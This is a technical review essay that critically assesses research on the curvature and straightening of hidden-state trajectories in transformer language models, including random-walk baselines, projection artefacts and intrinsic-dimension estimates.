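The random walk is the natural comparison for a layer path, because each layer adds a displacement to the previous state. Independent points are a better baseline for a token path, since successive tokens can be quite unlike one another. Real token paths usually fall between the two. If neighbouring states have a cosine similarity of ρ, states two apart have ρ², and so on, the same calculation gives a cosine of −(1 − ρ)/2 for the turn. With ρ = 0.5, the turn is about 104 degrees. The average turn in a token path can therefore fall from 120 to 104 degrees just because neighbouring states become more alike, even if the path has no consistent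 direction. Only an average below 90 degrees shows that successive displacements tend to point the same way.

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* applies the 90-degree baseline to the layer paths of single words, including one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences, and counts the turns far from 90 degrees. The paper treats many such turns as a sign that the space itself is curved. These turns show that successive layer updates are related, but not that the space is curved, since a path can also bend in flat space, as in the three-point example.

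Pandey and colleagues report average turns of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning prompts. These layer paths would be much straighter than a random walk, though the paper treats them as highly curved compared with those of simpler prompts. The values need independent confirmation because one of the paper's figure captions refers to "mock data".

The straightness ratio also has a baseline, which depends on the number of steps. A random walk of n equal steps ends about √n steps from its start, so its ratio is about 1/√n, or 0.18 for 32 steps and 0.10 for 100. For independent points, the ratio is about 1/n. A long text therefore tends to look less direct than a short one unless the researcher corrects for length.

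These baselines assume that the states are spread over many dimensions. If two coordinates dominate, angles behave as they would in a plane and can vary widely by chance. A safer baseline uses the model's own data. For a token path, we can shuffle the order of the states and measure the angles again. For a layer path, we can shuffle the displacements and add them up in the new order.

### Bends that exist only in the plot

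Papers on this subject usually include a two-dimensional picture of a path, which can easily hide a bend. If we plot only the first coordinate of the example path, the states lie at 0, 1 and 2, and the 45-degree turn disappears.

PCA can also create a bend. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that when a random walk of n steps is projected onto its k-th principal component, the position at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The position along the first component falls steadily, while the position along the second falls until halfway and then rises. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. That walk has 999 turns of about 90 degrees, but its plot shows a smooth curve with one turning point in the middle.

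The plot can look trustworthy because the first two components contain most of the variance, about 61% and 15% for a long random walk. Six are enough to reach 90%, so a walk through thousands of dimensions can seem to occupy only six. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about such turning points in plots of models during training. It treats the turn in its own plot as meaningful only because the model's error on unfamiliar data, measured separately, followed the same trend.

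*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) offers a check that doesn't require plotting the path. It compares the average squared distance between two states with the number of steps between them. For a high-dimensional random walk, the squared distance grows linearly with the number of steps. For a straight path at constant speed, it grows with the square of the number of steps, and for independent points it doesn't grow at all. The evolution of an influenza virus had seemed to move through a space of few dimensions, but this method suggested a random walk in at least ten.

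UMAP and t-SNE, two other popular methods, bend and stretch the space so that close neighbours stay close in the plot. Biologists use them to display measurements of single cells. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists false paths among their known artefacts. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion. For example, in high dimensions a hundred independent points like those above can all be about equally far apart, but in a plane at most three can.

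In reply, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, concede that these plots do not preserve distances but show that they can still preserve neighbourhoods and classes. This is a good reason to use the plots to look for groups of cells, but not to measure paths, whose lengths and angles depend on distances.

Projecting a path before measuring it can distort its angles. In an earlier version of the project, Manson measured angles after a UMAP projection, and these had a median correlation with the full-space angles of 0.47 in Gemma and −0.25 in LLaMA. Manson described LLaMA's bend as late and steep based on the projected paths, but in the full space, curvature was highest around layer 3 of 28.

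A projection chosen using the texts' labels can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Damirchi and colleagues plot the paths of correct and incorrect answers this way, and they acknowledge in the caption that the projection amplifies the separation. With 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions, some projection will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if we assign the texts to groups at random.

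Jiang and colleagues calculate their path measures in a projection chosen using correctness labels. They compare the displacements of correct and incorrect chains of reasoning, rescale the two groups, and keep the eight directions in which the correct chains move most relative to the incorrect ones. This choice favours larger displacements for correct chains, and also lower curvature, because κ divides by speed. Testing on new chains can show that the eight directions help to predict correctness. But researchers would have to measure the same chains in the full space to find out whether correct reasoning follows longer or smoother paths in the model as a whole.

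## Do models straighten the path of a sentence?

The most ambitious use of the turning angle has been in a hypothesis from vision research. A ball rolls smoothly across a table, but in a film of it, the brightness of each pixel jumps as the ball's edge passes. The film therefore follows a jagged path through the space of pixel values, and extending the line through the last two frames predicts the next one poorly. Olivier Hénaff and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the visual system re-encodes its input along a straighter path, so that the brain can predict by extending a line. They found support in experiments on human perception and later in recordings from macaque visual cortex. The image classifier AlexNet did not straighten its input, and they suggested that only systems with a predictive goal would do so.

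Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they are an obvious place to look. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested whether the token path of a sentence becomes straighter between the first layer and the middle ones. If it does, a model could predict its next hidden state by repeating the last displacement:

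predicted hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

For a path that has gone from 1 to 2, this gives 3.

### The evidence from GPT-2

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. Hosseini and Fedorenko gave it 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words. In each layer they measured the turning angle between successive displacements, averaged it over the sentence, and subtracted the average for the first layer. The angles fell from the early to the middle layers for all sentences. They then stayed level for some sentences and rose again for others, perhaps because the model has to turn its states back into words. An untrained copy of GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect.

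Across five models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, larger models straightened sentences more, with the fall in curvature growing roughly with the logarithm of model size. To test the effect of training data, Hosseini and Fedorenko trained four copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The model trained on 1 million words hardly straightened its sentences, and the next two did so progressively more. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that larger and better-trained models predict better because they straighten more. But the model trained on 1 billion words straightened no more than the one trained on 100 million, although ten times as much data would normally improve prediction considerably.

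They also compared curvature with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. A word with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Sentences with more surprising words tended to have more curved paths. The correlation was strongest near layer 20, at roughly 0.2 or less. They calculated the probabilities from counts of three-word sequences rather than from GPT-2, so surprisal was measured independently of curvature.

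Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and let it write the next seven, in what they call perhaps the most direct test. The model's continuations were straighter than the human ones from about layer 7 onwards. However, the model always chose the most probable token, so its text was very predictable. For example, after "He is a", it wrote "very good player, he is a", where the human author had written about a young pup. The test therefore largely repeats the finding about surprisal, and does not show that the model chose these words because they continued a straight line.

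### Straighter, but not straight

These results are changes in angle, and the paths still bend sharply. At layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, most sentences have an average turn of roughly 100 to 120 degrees, about 10 degrees less than at layer 1. As the previous section showed, a random walk turns by 90 degrees and a series of unrelated states by 120. The token paths therefore tend to double back even near their straightest.

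Linear extrapolation does not work for predicting the next state on such a path. If all steps have length s and the path turns by θ, the extrapolated state misses the true one by 2s sin(θ/2). Assuming that the state will not move gives an error of s, so extrapolation is better only if the turn is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, its error is 1.64s, which is 64% larger than the error from assuming no movement.

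The fall in angle could instead mean that the states change more slowly. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, analyse a simple random process in which each state is φ times the previous state plus fresh noise. Its average turning angle follows the formula from the previous section, with φ as the similarity between neighbouring states, so the angle falls towards 90 degrees as φ rises and the states change more slowly. The process has no tendency to keep moving in the same direction, and the best prediction of the next state is φhₜ, the current state scaled down by φ. This prediction improves as φ rises, so straighter paths are more predictable in this process, but not because the next state can be extrapolated from the path's direction.

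Hosseini and Fedorenko wrote that their results fit two explanations. Learning to predict text may lead a model to predict its own next state, or it may lead the model to retain slowly changing information about the context, which straightens the path as a side effect.

Xu and colleagues looked for straightening in the human brain, using fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. Angles calculated directly from the recordings were all above 100 degrees in an example participant and showed no pattern across brain regions, probably because of measurement noise. They therefore estimated φ for each region and converted it into an angle with the formula for their random process. This angle was lower in the prefrontal cortex than in the auditory cortex, by a median of 3.3 degrees. But the formula turns any slowing into straightening, so the fMRI result cannot be used to distinguish between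 the two explanations.

Their experiment on WavLM, a neural network for speech, is more informative because the network's states contain no measurement noise. The directly measured angle fell by about 40 degrees across the layers of the trained network and did not fall in an untrained one. Reversed speech produced less straightening, and scrambled speech much less. The angles that Xu and colleagues estimated from φ fell by less than the measured ones, so slower change, at least as this simple process describes it, does not account for all of the straightening. WavLM learned by filling in masked stretches of speech, which is a kind of prediction, but the original hypothesis was about predicting what comes next.

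### Learning a grid from the context

A language model can also learn from the text in front of it, without any change to its weights. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* examines whether paths straighten as this happens. The paper first repeats the basic result with Gemma-2-27B on 600 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of story passages whose last word can be predicted only from the whole passage. Straightening peaked around layers 15 to 25. It was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage. This fits both explanations, because shuffling destroys both the predictability of the text and its slowly changing context.

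In the more interesting test, the researchers placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and recorded the words along a random walk. The model saw only this list of words, followed by a new five-word walk on the same grid. After a long context, it gave higher scores to neighbouring words on the grid than to other words. The path of its representations through the new walk was also straighter than after a short context, by 0.75 standard deviations. Including the test walk once in the earlier context made almost no difference, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation.

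In a harder version, the researchers hid the grid by giving each of its 16 positions four words, such as four animals, and showing one of them at random when the walk reached that position. They also withheld certain pairs of words from the context, even though the words' positions were neighbours. The model still scored these unseen transitions higher after a longer context than after a short one, and their paths were straighter by 0.6 standard deviations.

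Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words. This is limited evidence of a link between the two, because the correlation is calculated from only five averages, and two quantities that both rise steadily with context length will generally be highly correlated.

In the grid task, extrapolation is also nearly useless. A random walker that has just moved right is about as likely to go back left as to continue right, so the last step barely helps to predict the next one. Knowing which words are neighbours does help. If the model moves the states of neighbouring words closer together as it learns the grid, the steps of the walk become shorter relative to the overall spread of the states. The angle then falls towards 90 degrees, just as it does when states change more slowly. The paper does not test this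 explanation, but it would account for both the better predictions and the straighter paths without any extrapolation.

### Correct answers without straighter paths

Straightening was less consistent when the model had to learn a rule from worked examples. In one task, the prompt gave eight countries with their capitals and then a ninth country. The researchers measured three parts of each example separately, using only cases that the model answered correctly. The path through the fixed text between question and answer became steadily straighter as the examples accumulated. The path through the question became much more curved after the first example. The path through the answer did not change significantly, and it showed no consistent pattern in the other tasks of this type.

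Riddles with five answer options gave a similar result. With eight solved riddles in the prompt, the path through the list of options was 1.8 standard deviations straighter than with none, but the path through the answer was 1.0 standard deviations more curved. The paper concludes that models have several strategies for using context and that only some of them straighten the path.

A turning angle needs three states, but an answer such as "Riga" may be only one or two tokens long. The angle at the answer therefore depends partly on the surrounding template, which could hide a change. Even so, these tasks are evidence against the idea that good prediction generally requires straightening. The repeated template straightened most reliably, and predicting it takes no knowledge of capitals.

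### Bending the path on purpose

The studies discussed so far are correlational, but *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* also includes two kinds of intervention. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when one next token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 3 bits when eight are. The study first compared entropy at each token with the average of the last three turning angles, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Entropy tended to be higher when the turns were sharper, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, which means the turning angles accounted for only roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation strengthened sharply around 0.7% of the way through training, when the paths also began to straighten.

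For the first intervention, the researchers pushed the hidden state of a single token in a middle layer and let the model continue from there. Each push was a fifth as long as the displacement to the next token. They tried 300 pushes per token and checked whether those that sharpened the turn also raised the entropy. They did when the pushes lay along the directions of the token's recent path, and most clearly when they lay in the plane of its last two displacements. Pushes in random directions, or along the directions in which the model's states generally vary most, showed no reliable relationship. The researchers conclude that entropy depends selectively on curvature along the path.

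The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because geometry alone would produce much of it. Pushing hₜ changes only one of the three angles, the one between hₜ₋₁ − hₜ₋₂ and hₜ − hₜ₋₁. A small push changes this angle mainly through the push's component in the plane of these two displacements. In 1,600 dimensions, nearly all of a random push lies outside that plane. This part can change the entropy in many ways, but its effect on the angle is almost the same whatever its direction. The correlation would therefore be close to zero even if bending the path made the model less certain. The study compares pushes that change the angle by similar amounts, but this does not remove the unrelated changes in entropy.

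Pushing the state within the plane changes the model's certainty, but the straighter path may not be the cause. To straighten the last turn, a push has to add some of the previous token's state and subtract some of the state before that, so the model may become more certain because it has received more information about the previous word. The same intervention can be described as a change in geometry or as steering with a particular vector, and the experiment cannot show which description explains the result. The relationship also depends on the layer. In late layers of Pythia it reversed, and sharper turns went with lower entropy. However, the pushes there also scrambled the ranking of the possible next tokens, and the researchers do not think the reversal is meaningful.

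The second intervention is a better test of whether straightening helps prediction. The researchers trained small 12-layer models on 100 million tokens, with an added penalty for curvature in layers 7 and 8. They trained other models with the opposite penalty, which favored sharper turns. Both penalties changed the paths as intended. The straighter models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and the more curved models had higher entropy on two of them. The researchers compared entropy only on sentences whose curvature moved in the intended direction under both penalties.

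But the validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, was about the same in all conditions. The straighter models were a little more confident but predicted no better. If extrapolation along a straight path were an important part of how these models predict, we would expect the more curved models to predict noticeably worse, and they did not. The changes may have been too small to matter, though, and the models were tiny by current standards. The study also cites work by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in which a related penalty helped models learn from less data. Straightness may therefore be useful during training even if a finished model does not extrapolate.

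### Reading times and the direction of the path

Human reading times provide a different test of whether the path matters. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to a model's hidden states for three successive words, extended it by one step, and measured how far the next word's state fell from the predicted point. The main measurements used layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2, and the reading times came from 181 people who had read ten stories one word at a time.

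The extrapolation error had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal and predicted reading times separately from it. Compared with unsurprising words close to the line, unsurprising words far from it took about 0.8% longer to read, while surprising words close to it took about 4% longer, so surprisal mattered much more. Many of the unsurprising words far from the line were connectives such as "and" and "that", which open a new part of the sentence. The error also predicted reading times in sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", where the last word forces readers to reinterpret what came before. This part of the study used only 24 items, and the effect weakened when the analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between them.

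Barenholtz also measured whether the path keeps its direction, using the absolute cosine between the fitted line and each displacement that follows. This is 1 if the two are parallel and about 0.03 for random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

| Layer of GPT-2 | Current word | 1 word later | 2 words later | 3 words later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Layer 12 (final) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

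Barenholtz concludes that direction disappears after one word "at the predictive layer", and that the model computes each word afresh from the full context instead of following a trajectory. This seems to contradict the straightening hypothesis. The "predictive layer" is layer 6, which Barenholtz used to predict reading times, not the model's output layer. Layer 6 is close to layers 7 and 8, where paths in a 12-layer GPT-2 are typically straightest according to the study of uncertainty, so a difference in layers does not explain the apparent contradiction.

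The measures differ, however, because an absolute cosine is the same for a reversal as for a continuation. If all the states are unrelated, the fitted line points from hₜ₋₃ to hₜ₋₁ and the current displacement starts at hₜ₋₁. The cosine between them is −0.5, as at any turn between unrelated states, and dropping the sign makes it 0.5. The next displacement shares no state with the line, so its cosine is close to zero. The observed value of 0.44 is therefore far above the baseline for random directions but slightly below the 0.5 that unrelated states would produce.

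Slowly changing states fit the measurements even better. In the random process of Xu and colleagues, φ = 0.2 gives absolute cosines of 0.44 for the current word and 0.09 for the next, almost exactly the values at layer 6. It also gives an average turn of 114 degrees, within the range that Hosseini and Fedorenko found in the middle of GPT-2 XL. However, the process predicts about 0.02 two words later, so it does not explain why the later values stay at 0.08. The two studies do not conflict, because the paths in the middle layers bend somewhat less than those in the first layer but still have hardly any persistent direction.

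The steady 0.54 in the final layer is not clear evidence of a persistent direction either. The absolute cosine between two random directions averages 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.50 in three. If a few coordinates vary far more than the others, as they do in Pythia 12B, the path could jump back and forth at random and still produce a similar value.

### The straightest point comes before the hardest word

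*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* found that the path is straightest at the final word of a sentence, where the next word is especially hard to predict. This is the opposite of what we would expect if straight paths made prediction easier. The study ran Qwen3-4B on the same collection of stories and measured curvature in the last layer as the cosine distance between successive displacements. Curvature rose just before the end of a sentence, fell to its lowest at the final word, and then recovered. Surprisal peaked at the first word of the next sentence. The curvature at the final word is calculated partly from the step to that next word, so the low curvature and the high surprisal involve the same step.

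Human readers also slowed down most at the final word. This differs from Barenholtz's result, in which words that left the path took longer to read, but the two studies used different models, layers and measures. Knowing whether a word ended a sentence considerably improved predictions of curvature but only slightly improved predictions of surprisal, even after the study accounted for grammatical complexity and changes of meaning. Curvature in this layer therefore appears to reflect the structure of the text more than how hard the text is to predict.

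Part of the pattern could be an artefact of how the study handled punctuation. It averaged the states of all tokens belonging to a word, including an attached full stop. If the states are unrelated and centred on zero, the average of two is closer to zero than a single state typically is. The turn at that word then falls from 120 to about 109 degrees, while the turns just before and after it rise to about 125. This resembles the reported rise, dip and recovery. Measuring the word and the full stop separately would show how much of the effect remains.

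### A correlate of prediction

Current evidence suggests that straightening is correlated with prediction but isn't the mechanism behind it. Training produces straightening, and it often occurs with predictable text. But the paths turn by 100 degrees or more, so models can't be predicting simply by continuing the line through their last two states, which was the idea that motivated the hypothesis. They might still extrapolate in a more complex way, such as along a curved surface or within a few dimensions that contribute little to the overall angle, but none of these studies has shown this.

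A model that retains the topic, the speaker and the grammatical frame of a sentence will predict better, and its successive states will have more in common. The slowly changing context would then be part of how the model predicts, and the smaller angle would be a by-product. Feature methods are better suited to testing this explanation because they can identify which information persists from word to word, whereas the angle only indicates that some does.

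Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train models on artificial sequences and vary how far back the useful context reaches. If paths straightened even when only the last few tokens mattered, slowly changing context could not be the cause. If they straightened only when distant context mattered, the case for next-state prediction would largely disappear.

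## What happens to the shape from the first layer to the last?

The model itself computes each step of a layer path, unlike the steps of a token path. Researchers hope the shape of a layer path will show where the kind of processing changes, for example where a model stops analysing the words it has read and starts preparing a prediction. They have looked for such changes in the layer paths of single tokens and in the cloud of states that many texts form at each layer.

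### A system whose rule keeps changing

A dynamical system, such as a ball rolling in a bowl, consists of a state and a rule for updating it. A transformer's residual stream works this way, with depth in place of time, so researchers have borrowed concepts from physics and neuroscience to describe it. The most popular is the attractor, a state or region that a system approaches from many starting points, such as the bottom of the bowl.

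Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, unlike a bowl, which keeps its shape while a ball rolls in it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) therefore calls the map from layer to layer non-autonomous, meaning that the rule changes at each step. Suppose that odd layers halve a number's distance to 0 and even layers halve its distance to 10. The number never settles and eventually alternates between about 3.3 and 6.7. Two different starting numbers still get closer together at every step, so we can ask whether the paths of different texts converge even without a fixed destination. A model also has only a few dozen layers, so there is no long run in which to settle. The bowl analogy fits text generation better, because the model reuses the same weights for each new token.

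### A common route through GPT-2

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They tracked the hidden state of each piece's last token, which the model uses to predict the next token, through the layers. The pieces differed in meaning and ending, but their paths all stayed close to one average path.

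To find out how many dimensions the bundle needs, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the most important directions after each layer and discarded the rest. When they kept 256, the model's predictions moved away from the original ones by only about 10% of the typical gap between predictions for unrelated texts. A quarter of the directions is therefore enough for most of the prediction, although a stricter tolerance would require more. These directions also rotate from layer to layer, so the path as a whole uses the full space. The researchers describe it as a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions.

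They then tried to predict the state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one:

x(later) = R(later) Λ R(earlier)ᵀ x(earlier) + error

The two R matrices contain the main directions of the cloud at each layer, and Λ contains the factor by which the cloud stretched along each direction. The errors resembled random noise whose variance grew by about 20% per layer. A linear classifier could not distinguish the predicted cloud from the real one.

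Most of this similarity follows from how the formula is built. R and Λ come from the clouds at both layers, so the predicted cloud has the right spread in every direction. If a layer randomly swapped the positions of all the texts, the formula would still reproduce the cloud but would be wrong about nearly every text. The errors for individual texts are a better test of the formula. In the fitted model, their size depends only on the layer being predicted, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is no more accurate than predicting it from layer 12. The formula describes how the cloud changes shape, but it seems to give little information about how any one text moves.

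Sarfati and colleagues also ran random tokens through the model. The tokens followed a similar path to real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In an untrained copy of GPT-2, the paths were straight and almost parallel. Training therefore bends the common path, but text doesn't have to make sense to follow the bend. The differences between texts must lie in their deviations from the common path, and a probe or an SAE is better suited to identifying those differences.

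### Circles that a random walk also makes

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the last token's state before the attention and before the MLP in each of the 32 layers, giving a path of 64 states. The steps between states grew longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model, and the MLPs moved the state further than attention did.

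However, successive states also became more similar in direction. Steps can get longer while turning the state less because the states themselves grow. A step of length 2 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by 11 degrees, while a step of length 4 turns a state of length 100 by only 2 degrees. Processing near the end therefore speeds up if we measure steps in a fixed unit, but slows down if we measure them relative to the state they change.

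Fernando and Guitchounts also report that individual coordinates had correlations above 0.8 from one state to the next. We would expect this in any set of coordinates, because adding a small update to a large vector leaves every coordinate nearly unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts find it unexpected because nothing in the architecture makes one set of coordinates special.

They also found a sharp early drop in mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and suggest that the early layers fundamentally transform the representation. But correlations rose at the same time, which would normally mean more shared information. The printed formula may explain the contradiction, because it sums probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers, and densities fall as values spread out. If the code follows the formula, growing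 activations alone could produce the drop.

Another analysis plotted each coordinate's rate of change across the layers against its value. The curves made an average of 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled. Fernando and Guitchounts liken the curves to unstable periodic orbits, but almost any fluctuating quantity circles in such a plot, because the curve moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative.

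A random walk circles just as much. If we estimate the rate of change at each layer from the two neighbouring values, as is usual, a random walk's curve turns an average of 64 degrees per step, or about 11 rotations over 64 states. The measured 10.74 is therefore what we would expect if each coordinate's successive updates were unrelated. A shuffle that moves each value together with its old rate of change would not reveal this, because it breaks the link between each rate and the neighbouring values, which is what makes the curve circle.

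Their perturbation experiment gives better evidence that layers respond to the hidden state they receive. They took the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that" and replaced the hidden state at one layer with various points in the plane of the first two principal components. If later layers had added the same updates as before, the new path would have run parallel to the original. Instead, after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the new path moved back towards the original. After changes at layer 0 it often ended far away, and a change at layer 31 left almost no layers for the path to recover.

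Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which fits poorly with the failure at layer 0 and the recovery at layer 23. The path may instead recover through attention. If the states of the prompt's earlier tokens remained intact, later layers could use them to rebuild what the replacement had erased. Blocking attention to those tokens after the change would test this.

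### Grouping words by meaning

Pandey and colleagues tested whether the paths of related inputs converge in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the models ten animals, ten vehicles and ten emotions, and scaled all states to length 1. Their convergence index is the average distance between a category and everything outside it, minus the average distance within the category. The index started near zero and peaked at 0.41 to 0.58, roughly 75–86% of the way through the layers. With randomly assigned categories, the peak was only 0.02 to 0.03.

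These results suggest that the later layers separate the categories more clearly than the early ones do, but the members of a category may not move closer together. If the distance within a category stays at 0.5 while the distance to other words grows from 0.5 to 1, the index rises from 0 to 0.5 without any two animals getting closer. Reporting the two distances separately would show whether the members converge.

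Pandey and colleagues also compared words with two meanings, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" for money. In GPT-2, the distance between a word's states for its two meanings grew from 0.11 to 0.67, starting about a fifth of the way through the model. Some growth is inevitable because the word starts from the same embedding in both sentences. The depth where growth starts is more informative because it indicates where the context begins to determine the meaning. The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 5.6-fold growth, but 0.11 to 0.67 is 6.1-fold, and the figure caption that mentions mock data gives 6.5-fold.

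The paper also claims that all three models go through the same three phases: encoding, elaboration and output preparation. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between successive layers was 0.35–0.55 in the first phase, 0.70–0.85 in the second and 0.60–0.70 in the third. In an untrained network it stayed above 0.92 throughout, so the differences between phases probably come from training. But the paper sets the phase boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, so they match across models by definition.

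The difference in turning angle between types of prompt may reflect length. Reworded phrases, such as "cat" and "a small cat", produced average turns of 15 to 18 degrees, much smaller than those for reasoning prompts, which contain two or three sentences. Attention has almost no other text to draw on in a one-word prompt, so a longer prompt gives the layers more to add whether or not it requires reasoning. A fair comparison would test the reasoning prompts against ordinary sentences of the same length.

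### Does emotional wording bend the path?

Manson tested whether the layer path responds to emotionally or morally charged wording, which the paper calls "concern". The experiment used 20 sets of prompts in seven domains: emotional, moral, perspective, logical, identity, environmental and nonsense. Each set has one neutral prompt and four charged ones, which are moderately negative, strongly negative, moderately positive and strongly positive. For example, "repeatedly" in "practice your delivery repeatedly" is replaced with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately".

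Manson ran all 100 prompts through Gemma3-1b, which has 26 layers, and LLaMA3.2-3b, which has 28, and measured the curvature κ with the output-weighted distance. The average curvature changed as follows relative to the neutral prompts:

| Wording | Gemma3-1b | LLaMA3.2-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, negative | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| Moderate, positive | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| Strong, negative | +1.3% | +0.9% |
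| Strong, positive | −0.5% | +0.7% |

In LLaMA, stronger wording produces more curvature, as expected, but every change is below 1%. Gemma shows no clear pattern, although Manson says charged prompts raised curvature in both models.

A second analysis averaged the absolute change in curvature over layers and tokens. In LLaMA, this average was 8–11% of the neutral curvature, depending on the wording. Charged wording therefore changes curvature noticeably, but the increases and decreases almost cancel out. Strong wording had significantly larger effects than moderate wording in LLaMA's positive prompts, both for curvature (p = 0.006) and for step length (p = 0.016). The other six comparisons, including all four in Gemma, were not significant. After a standard correction for eight tests, only the curvature result would remain significant, by a narrow margin.

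It is also unclear whether emotional or moral charge caused the changes, because the prompts differ in other ways. One pair contrasts "When managing the water table, measure regularly" with "When managing the water table, prevent decimation". The second has a different verb, a different grammatical structure and a much rarer final word, any of which could alter the path. Comparing moderate with strong wording is somewhat better because both versions are charged, but they still use different words, such as "nervously" and "desperately".

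Manson finds that the curvature hardly changes before the first charged word and takes this to confirm that semantic pressure bends the path. But tokens can't attend to later ones, so the states before that word must be the same in both prompts, and swapping any other word would produce the same pattern.

The study lacks a neutral swap as a control, such as replacing "regularly" with "weekly". If that bent the path as much as "desperately" does, emotional charge could not be the explanation. Manson acknowledges that the study has no synonym swaps, scrambled prompts or random-weight baselines, and that it did not test whether curvature affects what the models write. The study is also a single-author preprint on two small models. I would treat its main claim as a hypothesis that is easy to test.

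Curvature peaked around layer 3 in LLaMA and layers 5 to 6 in Gemma for both neutral and emotionally charged prompts, so the location of the peak doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Part of this early peak may come from the measure, since κ rises when steps are short and the output-weighted distance is hard to interpret in early layers. Pandey and colleagues, who used the turning angle, found the sharpest turns at roughly 20–45% of the depth. Together, these results are tentative evidence that the first half of a model redirects the state more than the second half does, though they don't identify what the model was computing in those layers.

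### Counting dimensions from two neighbours

The states of many texts at one layer form a cloud of points, and the cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. PCA can overestimate this number. For example, it finds two dimensions for the circle of weekdays, which has an intrinsic dimension of one.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate intrinsic dimension from only two distances for each state, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. If the states are spread evenly in d dimensions around that point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ centred on it. A smaller ball of radius r₂/x has 1/xᵈ of the volume, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is greater than x with probability 1/xᵈ.

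In one dimension, half of the ratios exceed 2. In two dimensions, half exceed 1.41, and in twenty, half exceed only 1.035. High-dimensional clouds therefore have neighbours at almost equal distances. For n states, the estimated dimension is

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

If ln μ averages 0.1, the estimate is 10. Rotating or enlarging the cloud doesn't change the ratios, so the growth of hidden states with depth does not affect the estimate.

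The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which we measure it. A rope looks one-dimensional from a distance but three-dimensional up close, and noise can similarly add dimensions to a cloud of states at small scales. Researchers can check for this by repeating the estimate with more distant neighbours. High dimensions also require very large samples. Halving the distance between neighbours in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many states. A change in dimension between layers, measured on the same texts, is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number at any one layer.

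### The cloud expands and then contracts

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach mainly to transformers trained on protein sequences and images. The intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and then stayed roughly constant or formed a second, shallower peak. Information about the data's content, such as a protein's family, was easiest to find just after the first peak, where the dimension reached a low point. Researchers could therefore use the change in dimension across layers to choose a layer for further work, without needing labels.

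Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) found a similar peak in language models, as they report in *Emergence of a high-dimensional abstraction phase in language transformers*. They studied five models and three collections of text. According to their analysis, three things coincide with the high-dimensional phase:

- The states represent the full linguistic content of the input for the first time.
- They become useful for other tasks for the first time.
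- The states of one model become good predictors of the states of another.

Models in which this phase began earlier also tended to predict text better, but with only five models, other differences between them could explain this.

The two papers studied different kinds of data and asked different questions, so their apparent disagreement about whether the useful information is found at the peak or after it may not be a real one. A state can first become useful for a task at one layer and be most useful at a later one.

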